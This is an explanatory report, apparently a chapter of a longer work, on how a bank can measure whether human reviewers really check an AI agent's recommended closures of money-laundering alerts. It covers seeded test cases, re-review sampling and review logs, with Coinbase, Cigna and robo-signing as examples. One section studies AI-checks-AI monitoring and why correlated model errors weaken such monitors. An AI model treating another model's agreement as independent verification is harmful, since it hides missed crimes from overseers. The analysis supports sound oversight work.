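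Riz à Porta and her or his colleagues also had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's fake images.

They judged 34 percent unrealistic. In some, the software had placed the threat badly, so that it seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In others, the threat was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These fakes are easier to find, so the hit rate probably overstates how many real weapons the screeners would catch. The rate is more useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more fakes also tend to do better in a separate certification test.

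Whether projection makes screeners better at finding real weapons is less certain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Catchpole and others in which detection rose at airports that adopted projection, compared with airports that had not. Screeners also found the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and much of the performance data is secret, so the best public evidence comes from laboratories.

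### Whether frequent tests improve detection

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the bursts of frequent targets that helped people in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments. People searched 1,000 X-ray images of bags, 2 percent of which contained a weapon. Ten bursts of 40 images, with feedback, were spread among these, and half of the burst images contained a weapon. With the bursts added, people missed no larger a share of the weapons in the 1,000 images than in the bursts.

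False alarms rose too, and people's sensitivity stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly made them more willing to flag a bag. Two later studies, one of baggage screeners and one of specialists who check cell samples for cervical cancer, found that bursts also improved sensitivity.

The effect of a burst fades within a few dozen images, so a burst each morning might wear off before the afternoon for a reviewer who handles 90 recommended closures a day. The breast screening researchers tried to avoid this by spreading test images through the whole session, so that 44 percent of all images contained a target. People found more targets and raised more false alarms, but the researchers found no convincing gain in sensitivity over having two people read each image. They had told participants about the tests beforehand, so seeding can probably still work if a bank tells its reviewers about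 it.

Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls and found that scattered tests worked about as well as a single block. In a later experiment with 81 students, scattered tests raised the share of rare targets found from 69 to 74 percent without adding false alarms. The tests helped even when students did not learn the answers, though those who did performed better overall.

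When students searched for both T and O but the tests contained only one of the letters, they got better at finding only that letter. So if a bank plants only test cases involving cash deposits, its reviewers might get no better at spotting false invoices.

Banks would also use far fewer test cases than the 81-student experiment, where they raised the share of images with a target from 20 to 40 percent. If the hypothetical bank adds 18 test cases a day to its 900 recommended closures, the share of wrong closures rises from 1 in 225 to about 1 in 42. To reach 1 in 10, it would need 96 test cases a day, and reviewing them would take almost one full-time reviewer at the present pace. With 18 a day, the bank can measure its catch rate well but should not count on raising it.

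Which answers the bank reveals may also matter. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were less willing to report a target when targets were rare, and this effect was larger in studies that gave feedback after every answer, where people were repeatedly told they had been right to say "nothing there". The studies differed in other ways too, but the result supports revealing the answers only for seeds, because reviewers who hear mainly about wrong closures may come to expect more of them.

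### A procedure for alerts

A bank could adapt the airport method in seven steps:

1. Choose a past case that began with an alert and ended in a SAR.
2. Disguise the customer by changing names, addresses and account numbers. Move all dates by 52 weeks, or a multiple of that, so that weekdays and seasons still fit.
3. Attach a plausible but wrong recommendation to close. One way is to withhold the decisive record from the agent and let it write the file.
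4. Insert the case at a random time, together with the records that a careful reviewer might search for.
5. Record the reviewer's outcome, the time spent and the records opened.
6. Reveal the test at once, whether or not the reviewer caught it, and show the evidence that mattered.
7. Remove the case before anyone files a report, contacts a customer or restricts an account.

The disguise needs care because a small change can destroy the pattern. If the bank based a seed on the café's deposits and raised every amount by 10 percent, the $9,600 deposit would become $10,560. The customer would no longer be staying under the reporting threshold, so closing the alert might be reasonable.

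The fourth step is the hardest technically. If the seed depends on the owner's second account, the reviewer must be able to find that account by searching, or they cannot pass the test. A customer who appears nowhere else in the bank's systems is also obviously fake. As at the airport, the safest design changes only what the reviewer sees. The bank keeps the invented records in a separate store that the review screen can read and writes nothing to the real customer database.

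If reviewers catch 13 or 14 seeds a day and spend 30 minutes writing up each one before learning it was a test, they waste almost a full working day between them. The software should therefore reveal the seed as soon as the reviewer chooses "escalate". But a reviewer could then click "escalate" on every alert, see whether it was a test, and change the answer if it wasn't. Requiring reviewers to write a sentence explaining their doubt before the reveal would make this slower, and a log of withdrawn escalations would show who did it often.

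With an early reveal, 18 seeds take about 76 minutes of the team's time a day. Preparing them takes more time. The bank needs 4,500 showings a year, or 450 different seeds if each reviewer sees each seed once. At an assumed 45 minutes per seed, that is about 48 working days. But colleagues may talk about a memorable case, so the bank may want to show each seed to fewer reviewers. If only three reviewers see each seed, the bank needs 1,500 seeds, which take about 160 working days to prepare.

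### Choosing the difficulty

A catch rate means little unless we know how hard the planted cases were to catch. The table shows three versions of the café's case, with assumed results for a month in which the bank plants 120 of each.

| Difficulty | What is wrong with the recommended closure | Where the reviewer can find it | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The narrative calls $37,000 normal but gives last July's takings as $12,000 | In the narrative | 114 of 120 |
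| Medium | The narrative mentions only "usual summer trade", and last July's takings were $12,000 | In a linked statement | 96 of 120 |
| Hard | The café's own figures are normal, but the owner makes similar deposits into a second account | In a search outside the file | 60 of 120 |

The team catches 270 of 360 seeds, or 75 percent. If the bank replaced the hard seeds with easy ones, the same reviewers working in the same way would catch 90 percent, so the bank should keep the mix constant and report each level separately. The separate results also show that reviewers in this example read the file and usually open the links, but often skip the search.

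*Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) adjusts the test images it uses in airport screening. TSA may replace an image that almost everyone finds, and it may re-examine one that screeners often miss in case it is unrealistically hard. A bank could do the same with its test cases, but one that everyone misses may still be fair, so an experienced investigator should work through it without a time limit. If the investigator finds the problem, the test case is hard but valid.

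### How reviewers recognise a fake

At the European airport, screeners judged 65 percent of the fakes unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent when it was in a bag. Nine screeners interviewed beforehand said that nothing outside the image, such as a noise or a delay, gave the fakes away.

An edited customer is probably also easier to hide in a busy account than in one with five transactions a month. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more of the fakes in bags, but keeping some in trays so that screeners don't neglect the trays. For the same reason, a bank should plant some seeds in simple accounts.

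A planted alert file can also contain clues that an X-ray image doesn't. A case number may be out of sequence, or a deposit may fall on a day when the branch was closed. The narrative may come from an older version of the agent and use phrases that reviewers no longer see. If a person writes the wrong narrative by hand, the mistake may be too obvious.

A bank can check for such clues by giving reviewers a set of cases, half seeds and half genuine wrong closures it has already found, and asking them to pick out the seeds. If the other half were ordinary closures, reviewers could identify the seeds by spotting their errors, which is what they are supposed to do. If reviewers can't tell seeds from genuine wrong closures, they will be right about half the time. With 200 guesses, a result above about 57 percent would suggest that something gives the seeds away.

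### What a catch rate can show

If the team catches 270 of 360 seeds in a 20-day month, its catch rate is 75 percent. Another 360 seeds of the same difficulty would have given a slightly different figure, so the bank should report a range. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the measured rate p and the number of seeds n:

range = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Setting z to 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval, meaning that about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

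| What the bank measures | Seeds caught | Catch rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team, one month | 270 of 360 | 75% | 70–79% |
| One reviewer, one month | 27 of 36 | 75% | 59–86% |
| One reviewer, eight months | 216 of 288 | 75% | 70–80% |
| One seed, shown to ten reviewers | 9 of 10 | 90% | 60–98% |

The team's figure is precise enough that a fall from 75 to 65 percent in a month would be unlikely to be chance, though a fall to 70 percent easily could be. The interval is too narrow if all ten reviewers see the same 36 cases, because one unusually hard case can produce ten misses. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between answers to the same case, the interval would widen to about 67 to 82 percent.

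A month's results are far too imprecise to rank individual reviewers. If all ten had a true catch rate of 75 percent, the luckiest would typically catch about 31 of 36 planted cases (86 percent) and the unluckiest about 23 (64 percent). A manager who saw those results would probably think the first reviewer was much better at the job.

Managers also have to read the catch rate alongside the share of ordinary closures that reviewers escalate. Suppose the team catches 75 percent of seeds and escalates 2 percent of ordinary closures, and these figures rise to 85 and 8 percent after management issues a warning. The team now sends about 54 more alerts a day to Level 2. Its sensitivity, calculated with the standard formula, has fallen from 2.7 to 2.4, so the reviewers have become more willing to escalate without getting better at recognising which closures are wrong.

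The bank also can't use seeds to measure how many errors the agent makes. If the agent went from four wrong closures a day to eight, reviewers could still catch 75 percent of the seeds while the number of missed cases doubled. The bank would have to re-review a sample of its closed alerts to notice the increase.

### Where seeding can go wrong

Seeds come from past cases, and criminals change their methods. Becker and colleagues' finding about the two letters suggests that practice with old schemes may not help with new ones. Seeds are also probably easier than the errors that get past everyone, because every case that ended in a SAR is one that somebody recognised. The bank can add cases based on recent official warnings, wrong closures found in re-reviews, and schemes its own investigators invent. Even then, it should use the catch rate mainly to follow changes over time, and not assume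 that reviewers catch the same share of real errors.

Managers may also use the scores to punish people. Suppose the bank copied the airports and sent anyone who caught less than 65 percent of a month's seeds for retraining. If all ten reviewers had a true rate of 75 percent, the bank would still send almost one of them for retraining each month, on average, because of bad luck alone. Reviewers who feared this would have good reason to warn one another about seeds. It is safer to discuss missed seeds with the reviewer as examples, publish only the team's rate and look at individual rates only after eight months or more.

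Managers whose own results depend on the tests have a similar incentive. TSA also tests screeners by having people carry prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015, a contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports where local TSA staff had been running them. At most of the airports, screeners did worse when the contractor tested them. According to GAO, TSA officials suspected that local tests had not stayed secret, and several airports had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. A bank should therefore have someone outside the review team choose and plant the seeds, and should not give the team's manager the schedule.

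Reviewers may hunt for fakes instead of judging alerts. This does little harm if the seeds look like genuine wrong closures, because reviewers have to look for the same errors to find either. It does harm if reviewers learn to check case numbers or writing style, and then relax when they find nothing odd. They may also relax after catching a seed if they think there are exactly two each day. Random timing and a varying daily number make that guess less useful.

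The objection with the greatest legal risk is that test records could end up in the real case system. Someone might file a SAR on an invented customer, or the agent might learn from a seed that a reviewer wrongly closed. Keeping seeds in a separate store prevents most of this, but the bank must also exclude them from its alert statistics and the agent's training data. It would be worse if the software labelled a real alert as a seed, because it would then remove a possible crime from the queue and tell the reviewer they had passed a test. Each evening, someone should check every removed case against the list of planted ones.

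Seeding can also stop. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14 percent of US airports sent TSA no projection results. TSA attributed this to new X-ray machines, on which projection had been switched off because of software problems, and to older machines, from which staff had to upload data by hand. It had no routine for checking that every airport had reported. TSA agreed to GAO's recommendations to collect complete data and analyse them nationally. A bank could lose its test cases in the same way when it updates its agent or review screen, which is when it most needs to know how reviewers are doing.

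### Advice to banks

Leigh Coney, the consultant who suggested moving reviews between teams, also told American Banker in June 2026 that companies should periodically plant errors in AI output, track whether reviewers find them and share the results anonymously with the whole team. His advice concerns AI output in general, not money-laundering alerts, and the article names no bank that has followed it. The airport and laboratory results support planting errors more strongly as a way to measure detection than as a way to improve it. Sharing the results anonymously makes sense because one reviewer's scores for a month are mostly noise.

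Coney also proposed audits of errors that reviewers missed, a weekly "AI skeptic" who looks for mistakes, and occasional reviews by outside specialists, who are less used to the AI's work. An outside specialist could also write new test cases, so that no regular reviewer would know them in advance.

Coney suggests that reviewers rate their confidence before and after checking, and treats high confidence combined with low accuracy as a sign of complacency. This fits well with seeding because the bank knows the right answer to every seed. The ratings could also help the bank choose a remedy. Suppose the team misses 90 seeds in a month. If reviewers were sure of 80 of those closures, they had probably noticed nothing wrong, and may need more time or better access to records. If they were instead unsure of 60, they had doubts and signed anyway, so the bank should first look at what makes it hard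 for them to disagree.

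## Re-reviewing a sample of closed alerts

Seeded cases can't measure how many real errors get past reviewers. To find that out, someone has to investigate closed alerts a second time, which is called quality assurance re-review. Reinvestigating all 900 alerts the hypothetical team closes each day would take 26 people, so a bank normally re-reviews only a sample.

With a small sample, reviewers can quickly spot a team that ignores the evidence. They need a far larger sample to estimate how many suspicious customers the team has cleared, because a good agent wrongly closes few alerts.

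### Skipped evidence and wrong outcomes

When re-reviewing a closed alert, a re-reviewer can find a procedural failure, meaning the original reviewer didn't examine the evidence they should have, or a wrong outcome, meaning the alert should have gone to Level 2.

Procedural failures and wrong closures can each occur without the other, and their rates can be far apart. If the hypothetical reviewers signed every recommended closure without reading it, all their closures would be procedural failures, but only one in 225 would be wrong.

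Checking whether the reviewer followed procedure is quicker than checking whether the decision was right. To check procedure, the re-reviewer looks in the file for details that show the reviewer opened the right records, such as the amount of last July's largest deposit. Checking the decision takes 12 minutes because the re-reviewer has to repeat the investigation from the evidence.

The bank's software should draw the sample at random after reviewers have signed, so that nobody knows in advance which files a colleague will reopen. If a supervisor picks the files, the sample may contain too many tidy ones. The software also has to draw from all closures, including any automatic ones.

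### Coinbase's contractors

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase fell behind on its alerts in 2021 because its business grew much faster than its compliance staff. According to a 2023 consent order from the New York State Department of Financial Services, customer sign-ups in May 2021 were 15 times the January 2020 level. By the end of 2021, more than 100,000 alerts were waiting for review, many of them months old.

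Coinbase told the Department that it could clear the backlog by the end of February 2022, and hired more than 1,000 contractors to "burn through" it. It could not scale its training to so many people and did not properly track who attended. The contractors' firms checked the quality of their own work, though not always to Coinbase's standards, and at first Coinbase had no system for auditing those checks.

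By March, Coinbase had found serious problems with some contractors' work through its quality assurance reviews. In April, it told the Department that it had resolved the backlog. In May, it hired an audit firm to examine three contractors that had together cleared about 73,000 alerts.

The audit firm reported in July that more than half of the alerts it sampled had failed the quality check. One contractor had a 96 percent failure rate in a sample of 186 alerts of one type, and Coinbase decided to re-review all of the roughly 11,000 alerts the contractor had cleared. In August, it added about 41,000 alerts from another contractor, which had a 73 percent failure rate on one type of alert. The Department heard about these problems only in July. Coinbase paid a $50 million penalty for these and other failings and agreed to spend another $50 million on compliance.

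The drop in open alerts did not show that the contractors had failed to investigate some of them properly. Coinbase learned from the sample that it had to re-review about 52,000 alerts it had counted as finished, about half as many as were in the original backlog.

A sample of 186 was large enough because failures were so common. If half of a contractor's closures fail, five files picked at random will include at least one failure 97 percent of the time. Coinbase could probably have found the problem in the first week by re-reviewing a handful of files from each contractor.

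The failure rates don't measure how many suspicious customers the contractors cleared. The Department doesn't explain what counted as a failure, and the two highest rates each cover a single kind of alert. The Department describes possible money laundering and potential drug trafficking that Coinbase at first failed to catch because of the backlog, but it doesn't link these cases to alerts the contractors closed.

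According to the OCC (2010), HSBC's US bank reviewed a backlog of alerts that examiners had criticised, and then filed a "substantial number" of late SARs. This was a first review rather than a re-review, but it shows that some of the alerts concerned activity that the bank itself considered worth reporting.

### How large a sample has to be

Suppose the hypothetical reviewers sign every closure the agent recommends. In a month of 20 working days, they close 18,000 alerts, 80 of them wrongly. The share of wrong closures, p, is 0.44 percent. If the bank re-reviews n closures chosen at random, then:

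chance of seeing no error = (1 − p)^n

Each file has a 99.56 percent chance of having been closed correctly, and the formula multiplies these chances together for all the files in the sample.

| Closures re-reviewed in a month | Chance of seeing no error | Errors expected | Hours at 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 0.2 | 10 |
| 200 | 41% | 0.9 | 40 |
| 675 | 5% | 3 | 135 |
| 900 | 2% | 4 | 180 |

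A bank that re-reviews 200 closures a month will therefore find no errors in about two months out of five, even though the reviewers who sign off the closures check nothing. As a rule of thumb, when a sample of n files contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For 200 files that is 1.5 percent, or 270 wrong closures a month, more than three times the number this agent produces.

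If the bank re-reviews 900 files, it almost always finds at least one wrong closure, but it still can't estimate the monthly total well. If it finds four, the 95 percent interval runs from about 30 to 205 wrong closures a month.

The sample also can't show whether reviewers are catching any of the agent's errors. On average, it would contain four wrong closures if they caught none and two if they caught half. But a team that catches none will still have two or fewer in its sample about 24 percent of the time, and a team that catches half will have three or more about 32 percent of the time. Exactly three is almost equally likely with either team.

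After six months, the expected counts would be 24 and 12. A bank that drew the line at 18 would then mistake one team for the other less than one time in ten. This comparison assumes that the bank knows how many errors the agent makes, which it normally doesn't. It can avoid the assumption by using the closures that reviewers overturned and Level 2 upheld:

catch rate = upheld overturns ÷ (upheld overturns + estimated misses)

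Suppose Level 2 upholds 240 overturned closures in six months, and re-reviewers find 12 errors in a 5 percent sample of the remaining closures. That suggests about 240 errors among all the remaining closures, so the catch rate is about 50 percent. Because 12 is a small number, the uncertainty is large, and the interval runs from about 36 to 66 percent.

All these figures assume that re-reviewers recognise every wrong closure in the sample. If they recognise 70 percent, as the hypothetical reviewers do when they work from the evidence alone, they find 2.8 wrong closures a month in a sample of 900 instead of four, and the chance of finding none rises from 2 to 6 percent. The bank would also underestimate the total number of wrong closures unless it corrected for this.

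A bank needs far fewer files to measure procedural failures. A sample of 900 files a month includes 90 from each of the ten reviewers. If 18 of one reviewer's 90 files fail on procedure, that reviewer's true failure rate is probably between 13 and 29 percent, which is precise enough to justify raising it with the reviewer. The same 90 files would contain only 0.4 wrong closures on average, so a manager should not compare individual reviewers on outcomes.

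### Choosing more of the risky closures

A bank can find more errors with the same effort by re-reviewing more of the closures that are most likely to be wrong. Suppose again that it can identify 100 risky closures a day, which contain two of the day's four errors. In a month, 40 of the 2,000 risky closures are wrong, and so are 40 of the other 16,000.

If the bank takes 600 files from the risky group and 300 from the rest, it will find about 13 errors instead of four. But 13 errors in 900 files look like an error rate of 1.4 percent, over three times the true rate. To correct this, the bank has to scale up each group separately:

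estimated wrong closures = (errors found in risky group × 2,000 ÷ 600) + (errors found in the rest × 16,000 ÷ 300)

Each error found in the risky group then counts as about three wrong closures, and each one found in the rest counts as about 53. The estimate is correct on average, at 80, but it can be badly wrong in any one month, because the 300 ordinary files will contain no error nearly half the time and a single error among them adds about 53 to the total.

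| Risky files re-reviewed | Other files re-reviewed | Errors found, on average | Typical error in the estimate of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 4 | ±39 |
| 230 | 670 | 6 | ±35 |
| 600 | 300 | 13 | ±47 |

The sample that finds the most errors therefore gives the worst estimate of how many there are. The method in the last row suits a bank that mainly wants to correct mistakes, and the second suits one that wants to know whether its reviewers are getting better or worse. Either way, the bank needs to include some files from the ordinary group, because errors there could show that its idea of a risky closure is out of date.

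### Hiding the first outcome

A re-reviewer who opens a file marked "closed, no concerns" starts out knowing the earlier conclusion, much like a reviewer who sees the agent's verdict. The largest body of evidence on hiding earlier conclusions from second reviewers comes from breast cancer screening, where two people read each woman's mammograms and either can ask for her to be recalled for more tests.

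*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.1 million women in England to compare second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not. When the first reader had asked for a recall at a woman's first screening, second readers agreed 74.7 percent of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8 percent if they couldn't. When the first reader had cleared the woman, second readers asked for a recall in 2.3 percent of cases whether or not they could see the decision.

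A closed alert is more like a mammogram that was cleared than one that led to a recall, so this is discouraging for blind re-review. However, the screening centres chose whether to hide the first decision, so they may have differed in other ways. First readers, whom the practice couldn't have influenced directly, also recalled fewer women at centres where the second reader worked blind.

Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which blind double reading found 83 percent of cancers, compared with 76 percent for open double reading. Blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. No third person settled disagreements in that programme.

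An independent second review can find cases the first one missed. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms on which the first reader found 616 cancers. The second reader, without seeing the first reader's result, recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. This raised the number of cancers found by 13 percent, but the other 530 recalls were needless. Doctors can confirm a cancer with a biopsy, though, whereas Level 2 may investigate a customer for a day and still be unsure.

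Hiding an alert's first outcome from re-reviewers doesn't work if the sample contains only closures, because they already know the outcome of every file. The bank has to mix in some escalated alerts and remove the agent's narrative as well as the signature. Adding 15 escalated alerts to 45 closures a day would make a quarter of the files escalations and take three more hours of work a day.

If Level 2 has already confirmed that those extra files deserved escalation, the bank can also count how many of them the re-reviewers recognise. This gives a rough estimate of the rate assumed above to be 70 percent, although it is probably too high, since somebody has already recognised each of those cases once.

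### Choosing the checkers

Re-reviewers also need a reason to report what they find. At CommunityBank of Texas, the analysts who closed the alerts also checked one another's work. Coinbase's contractors had a similar conflict of interest, because a firm that reported its own failures might have lost the work.

An outside firm has less to lose by finding errors, but it costs more and knows less about the bank's customers. It also depends on the bank for its next contract. New York requires cryptocurrency companies to test their anti-money-laundering programmes independently, but lets either qualified staff or an outside party do it. Staff who close no alerts could reasonably do the daily re-reviews, with an outside firm repeating some of their work once a year. The daily checkers should not report to the manager whose team they check, and the bank should not give them a target for the number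 of failures.

Checkers can rubber-stamp too, so the bank should also include a few seeded cases in their files. It can also have two checkers examine the same 50 files independently. If they often disagree about what counts as a procedural failure, a change in the failure rate may only mean that a different person did the checking.

### What 45 re-reviews a day cost

A sample of 900 closed alerts a month is 45 a day. At 12 minutes each, re-reviewing them takes nine hours a day, which is the work of 1.3 people. At $100,000 per person, that costs about $130,000 a year.

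Over a year of 250 working days, the sample would contain about 50 of the agent's 1,000 wrong closures. If re-reviewers recognised 70 percent of those, the bank would pay about $3,700 for each error found, close to the $3,400 per error for a larger team that catches half of them. Re-review is therefore not a cheap way to catch individual errors. It is worth paying for mainly because it shows whether the other 95 percent of closures are sound.

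The nine hours also leave out the time spent on false alarms. If re-reviewers wrongly object to 5 percent of the harmless closures, they will raise about 45 false alarms a month along with 2.8 valid objections. A manager who counted every objection as an error would report an error rate of over 5 percent, when the true rate is 0.44 percent, so someone has to settle the objections first. Sending all 48 to Level 2, at two to eight hours each, would take five to 19 hours a day, possibly more than the re-review itself. A second re-reviewer could screen them first, which would take half an hour a day in total, and pass on only those that still look suspicious.

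Re-reviewing 45 files a day takes the same work as re-reviewing 2,700 at the end of each quarter. But with quarterly reviews, a procedural failure that starts in the first week of January would go unnoticed until the end of March, leaving the bank with more closures to reopen.

### A second agent that checks every closure

Suppliers can use software to re-check all 900 closures a day instead of a sample. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for drafting SARs in which one agent checks the quality of the narrative as other agents write it. Human investigators still review the drafts.

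Suppose the hypothetical bank buys a second agent that, like the first, finds nine in ten suspicious alerts. If the two made their mistakes independently, the second would flag an average of 3.6 of the first agent's four wrong closures each day, leaving 0.4 for a person to catch.

Recent experiments suggest that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. Buying the second agent from a better supplier may therefore help less than expected.

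Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested how well one model checks another's confident mistakes. Two cheap models, which return only probabilities, and three ordinary language models made the same 5,003 judgments about work such as student essays and chatbot replies. On the errors that the cheap models were most sure of, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time for one cheap model and 86.5 percent for the other. If the errors had been independent, this would have happened about half the time. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated these errors.

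Rao and Callison-Burch counted any disagreement with the human raters as an error, so some of those shared errors may only reflect unwritten standards that the raters applied. Neither experiment involved money laundering.

Adding more agents helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The study uses a formula for the number of independent votes that a panel is worth:

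effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Two such models would be worth 1.4, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, although nine independent voters of the same accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together. On the same sentences, Kohli puts human annotators at 5.8 effective votes, so people may be better than models at catching one another's mistakes.

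The sentences in that test were often ambiguous, which may have made shared mistakes more common. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten models that compared pairs of answers. The ten models were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training run did not remove the shared errors.

Suppose the bank's second agent repeats 85 percent of the first agent's wrong closures. It flags the other 15 percent, which is an average of 0.6 of the four wrong closures each day, or 12 a month. If reviewers recognise 70 percent of these as errors, the bank recovers about eight cases a month. That is a small part of the 80 wrong closures a month, but three times what the human sample finds. The second agent will also flag some harmless closures. If it flags 20 a day, reviewing them takes four hours, less than half the time the sample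 takes.

Even a second agent with much the same weaknesses can therefore be worth running to catch errors, but it is dangerous to rely on it to measure how many there are. A bank that did so would count 12 wrong closures a month when there are 80, and might decide that it no longer needs human reviewers. Kim and colleagues found a similar distortion when they used one model to grade others. The grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

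A check that uses different evidence is more promising than another agent reading the same file. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) makes a related argument that, in panels of models, average measures of independence can overlook a check that is valuable only in a small, identifiable group of cases. For the café, that check could be a database search for every account sharing the owner's name, address or phone number. The search involves no judgment and would be useless on most alerts, but it would find the second account that both agents missed.

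Before relying on a second agent, the bank can run it on 100 of the first agent's wrong closures that people have already found and count how many it would also close. These should be real mistakes, not seeded cases made by hiding a record from the first agent. The second agent would see that record and so appear more independent than it is. Once the second agent is in use, the human sample should include plenty of closures that both agents approved, since on these assumptions they include 3.4 of the day's four wrong closures.

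## Reading the review logs

The hypothetical bank re-reviews only 45 of the 900 alerts it closes each day, but its case system, where reviewers open and sign alerts, logs all 900. The log typically records when a reviewer opened the alert, which documents they viewed and when they signed. Software can search the log for reviews too quick or too incomplete to have been real, at almost no cost per alert.

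A log can provide strong evidence that a reviewer skipped a document, since a document they never opened can hardly have changed the outcome. It is much weaker evidence that they examined one, because people can open documents without reading them.

### What each trace can show

| Trace in the log | Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to fake a good trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the case | Too short to read the file | The reviewer had opened the alert earlier | Leave the page open |
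| Documents opened | Nobody opened the decisive record | The reviewer knew it from another alert | Click every link |
| Order of opening | The reviewer chose an outcome first | The reviewer was double-checking | Open the records first |
| Edits to the agent's draft | None in hundreds of files | The drafts were right | Change a few words |
| Wording of reasons | The same sentence for many customers | The alerts really were alike | Have a chatbot rephrase it |
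| Pace through the day | Faster work as the target approaches | Easy alerts came last | Slow down on a few alerts |

The records a reviewer opens and the edits they make are better evidence of careful review than the agreement rate, which is nearly the same for careful and careless teams. The order in which they open records is especially useful. A reviewer who selects "close" before opening last July's statement to copy a figure into the reasons field had probably already decided. Edits are useful evidence only if they change something that matters. Correcting last July's takings suggests that the reviewer compared the draft with a record, but changing punctuation doesn't.

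Daily averages can hide a change of pace. Suppose a reviewer spends 4.5 minutes on each of the day's first 80 alerts and three minutes on each of the last 20. The average is still 4.2 minutes. Over 20 days, this reviewer disagrees with the agent on 32 of the 1,600 earlier alerts but only two of the 400 later ones, compared with the eight expected at the earlier rate. If alerts arrive in random order, a split this uneven would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time. With ten reviewers, though, at least one would show such a pattern by chance in about one month in five, so the bank should check whether the whole team shows it. Even then, the bank can't tell from the log whether the cause is tiredness or pressure to meet the target, since both are strongest at the end of the day.

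### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute over review times concerns Cigna, a US health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims where the procedure didn't match the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took about ten seconds to sign 50.

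Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented a process for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In its fuller account, Cigna says the process covers about 50 tests and treatments, automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it checks, and uses no algorithms or AI. It says medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim.

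The 1.2-second figure came from internal spreadsheets that tracked how fast the doctors worked, ProPublica wrote in a follow-up. The blog Angry Bear quotes later ProPublica reporting that Cigna's dashboards for January and February 2022 gave each task a "handle time", which Cigna described as an average. An average can't show how long a doctor spent on any particular claim. A doctor who studied one claim in 100 for two minutes and signed the other 99 instantly would also average 1.2 seconds. Another blog, Ethical Psychology (2024), quotes reporting that Cigna told the reporters the dashboard, and calculations based on it, might be wrong, but would not say what the errors were.

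Denial counts provide a check that doesn't depend on handle times. According to ProPublica, one doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had 9.5 seconds for each. Even if the true count were a sixth of that, she would have had less than a minute per claim.

A doctor could perhaps compare two codes with a familiar policy in 9.5 seconds, but could not study a patient's file. Whether the reviews were adequate therefore depends on what Cigna had promised. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit proceed because Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. A bank should likewise write down which records a reviewer must examine before closing each type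 of alert, so that it has a standard to compare its logs with.

The time per claim also doesn't show which denials were wrong. One patient, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. A bank gets no such appeals when it wrongly closes a case.

No court has yet decided whether Cigna's process was unlawful. In March 2025, the judge dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim for benefits but let them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and California's unfair competition law. One plaintiff left the case under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) dated August 12, leaving two named plaintiffs. Later that month, the parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. If the judge approves, their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed]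 Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) would give the plaintiffs until October 29, 2026, to file their arguments for a class action, and Cigna would answer in January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### Certifying records that nobody read

A signature can also include a statement about what the signer knows. In 2010, court testimony revealed that employees of large US mortgage companies had been signing foreclosure affidavits in bulk, swearing that they had personal knowledge of accounts they had not examined. This became known as robo-signing. Many of the borrowers had fallen behind on their payments, so an affidavit could state the debt correctly and still be false about what the signer knew.

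A bank creates a similar risk if its sign-off button reads "I have reviewed all the evidence". When a reviewer clicks it after nine seconds, the bank stores a false statement alongside the log that disproves it. A more accurate label would name the records that the procedure requires reviewers to read, and the case target would have to allow time to read them.

### Busy reviewers who miss the error

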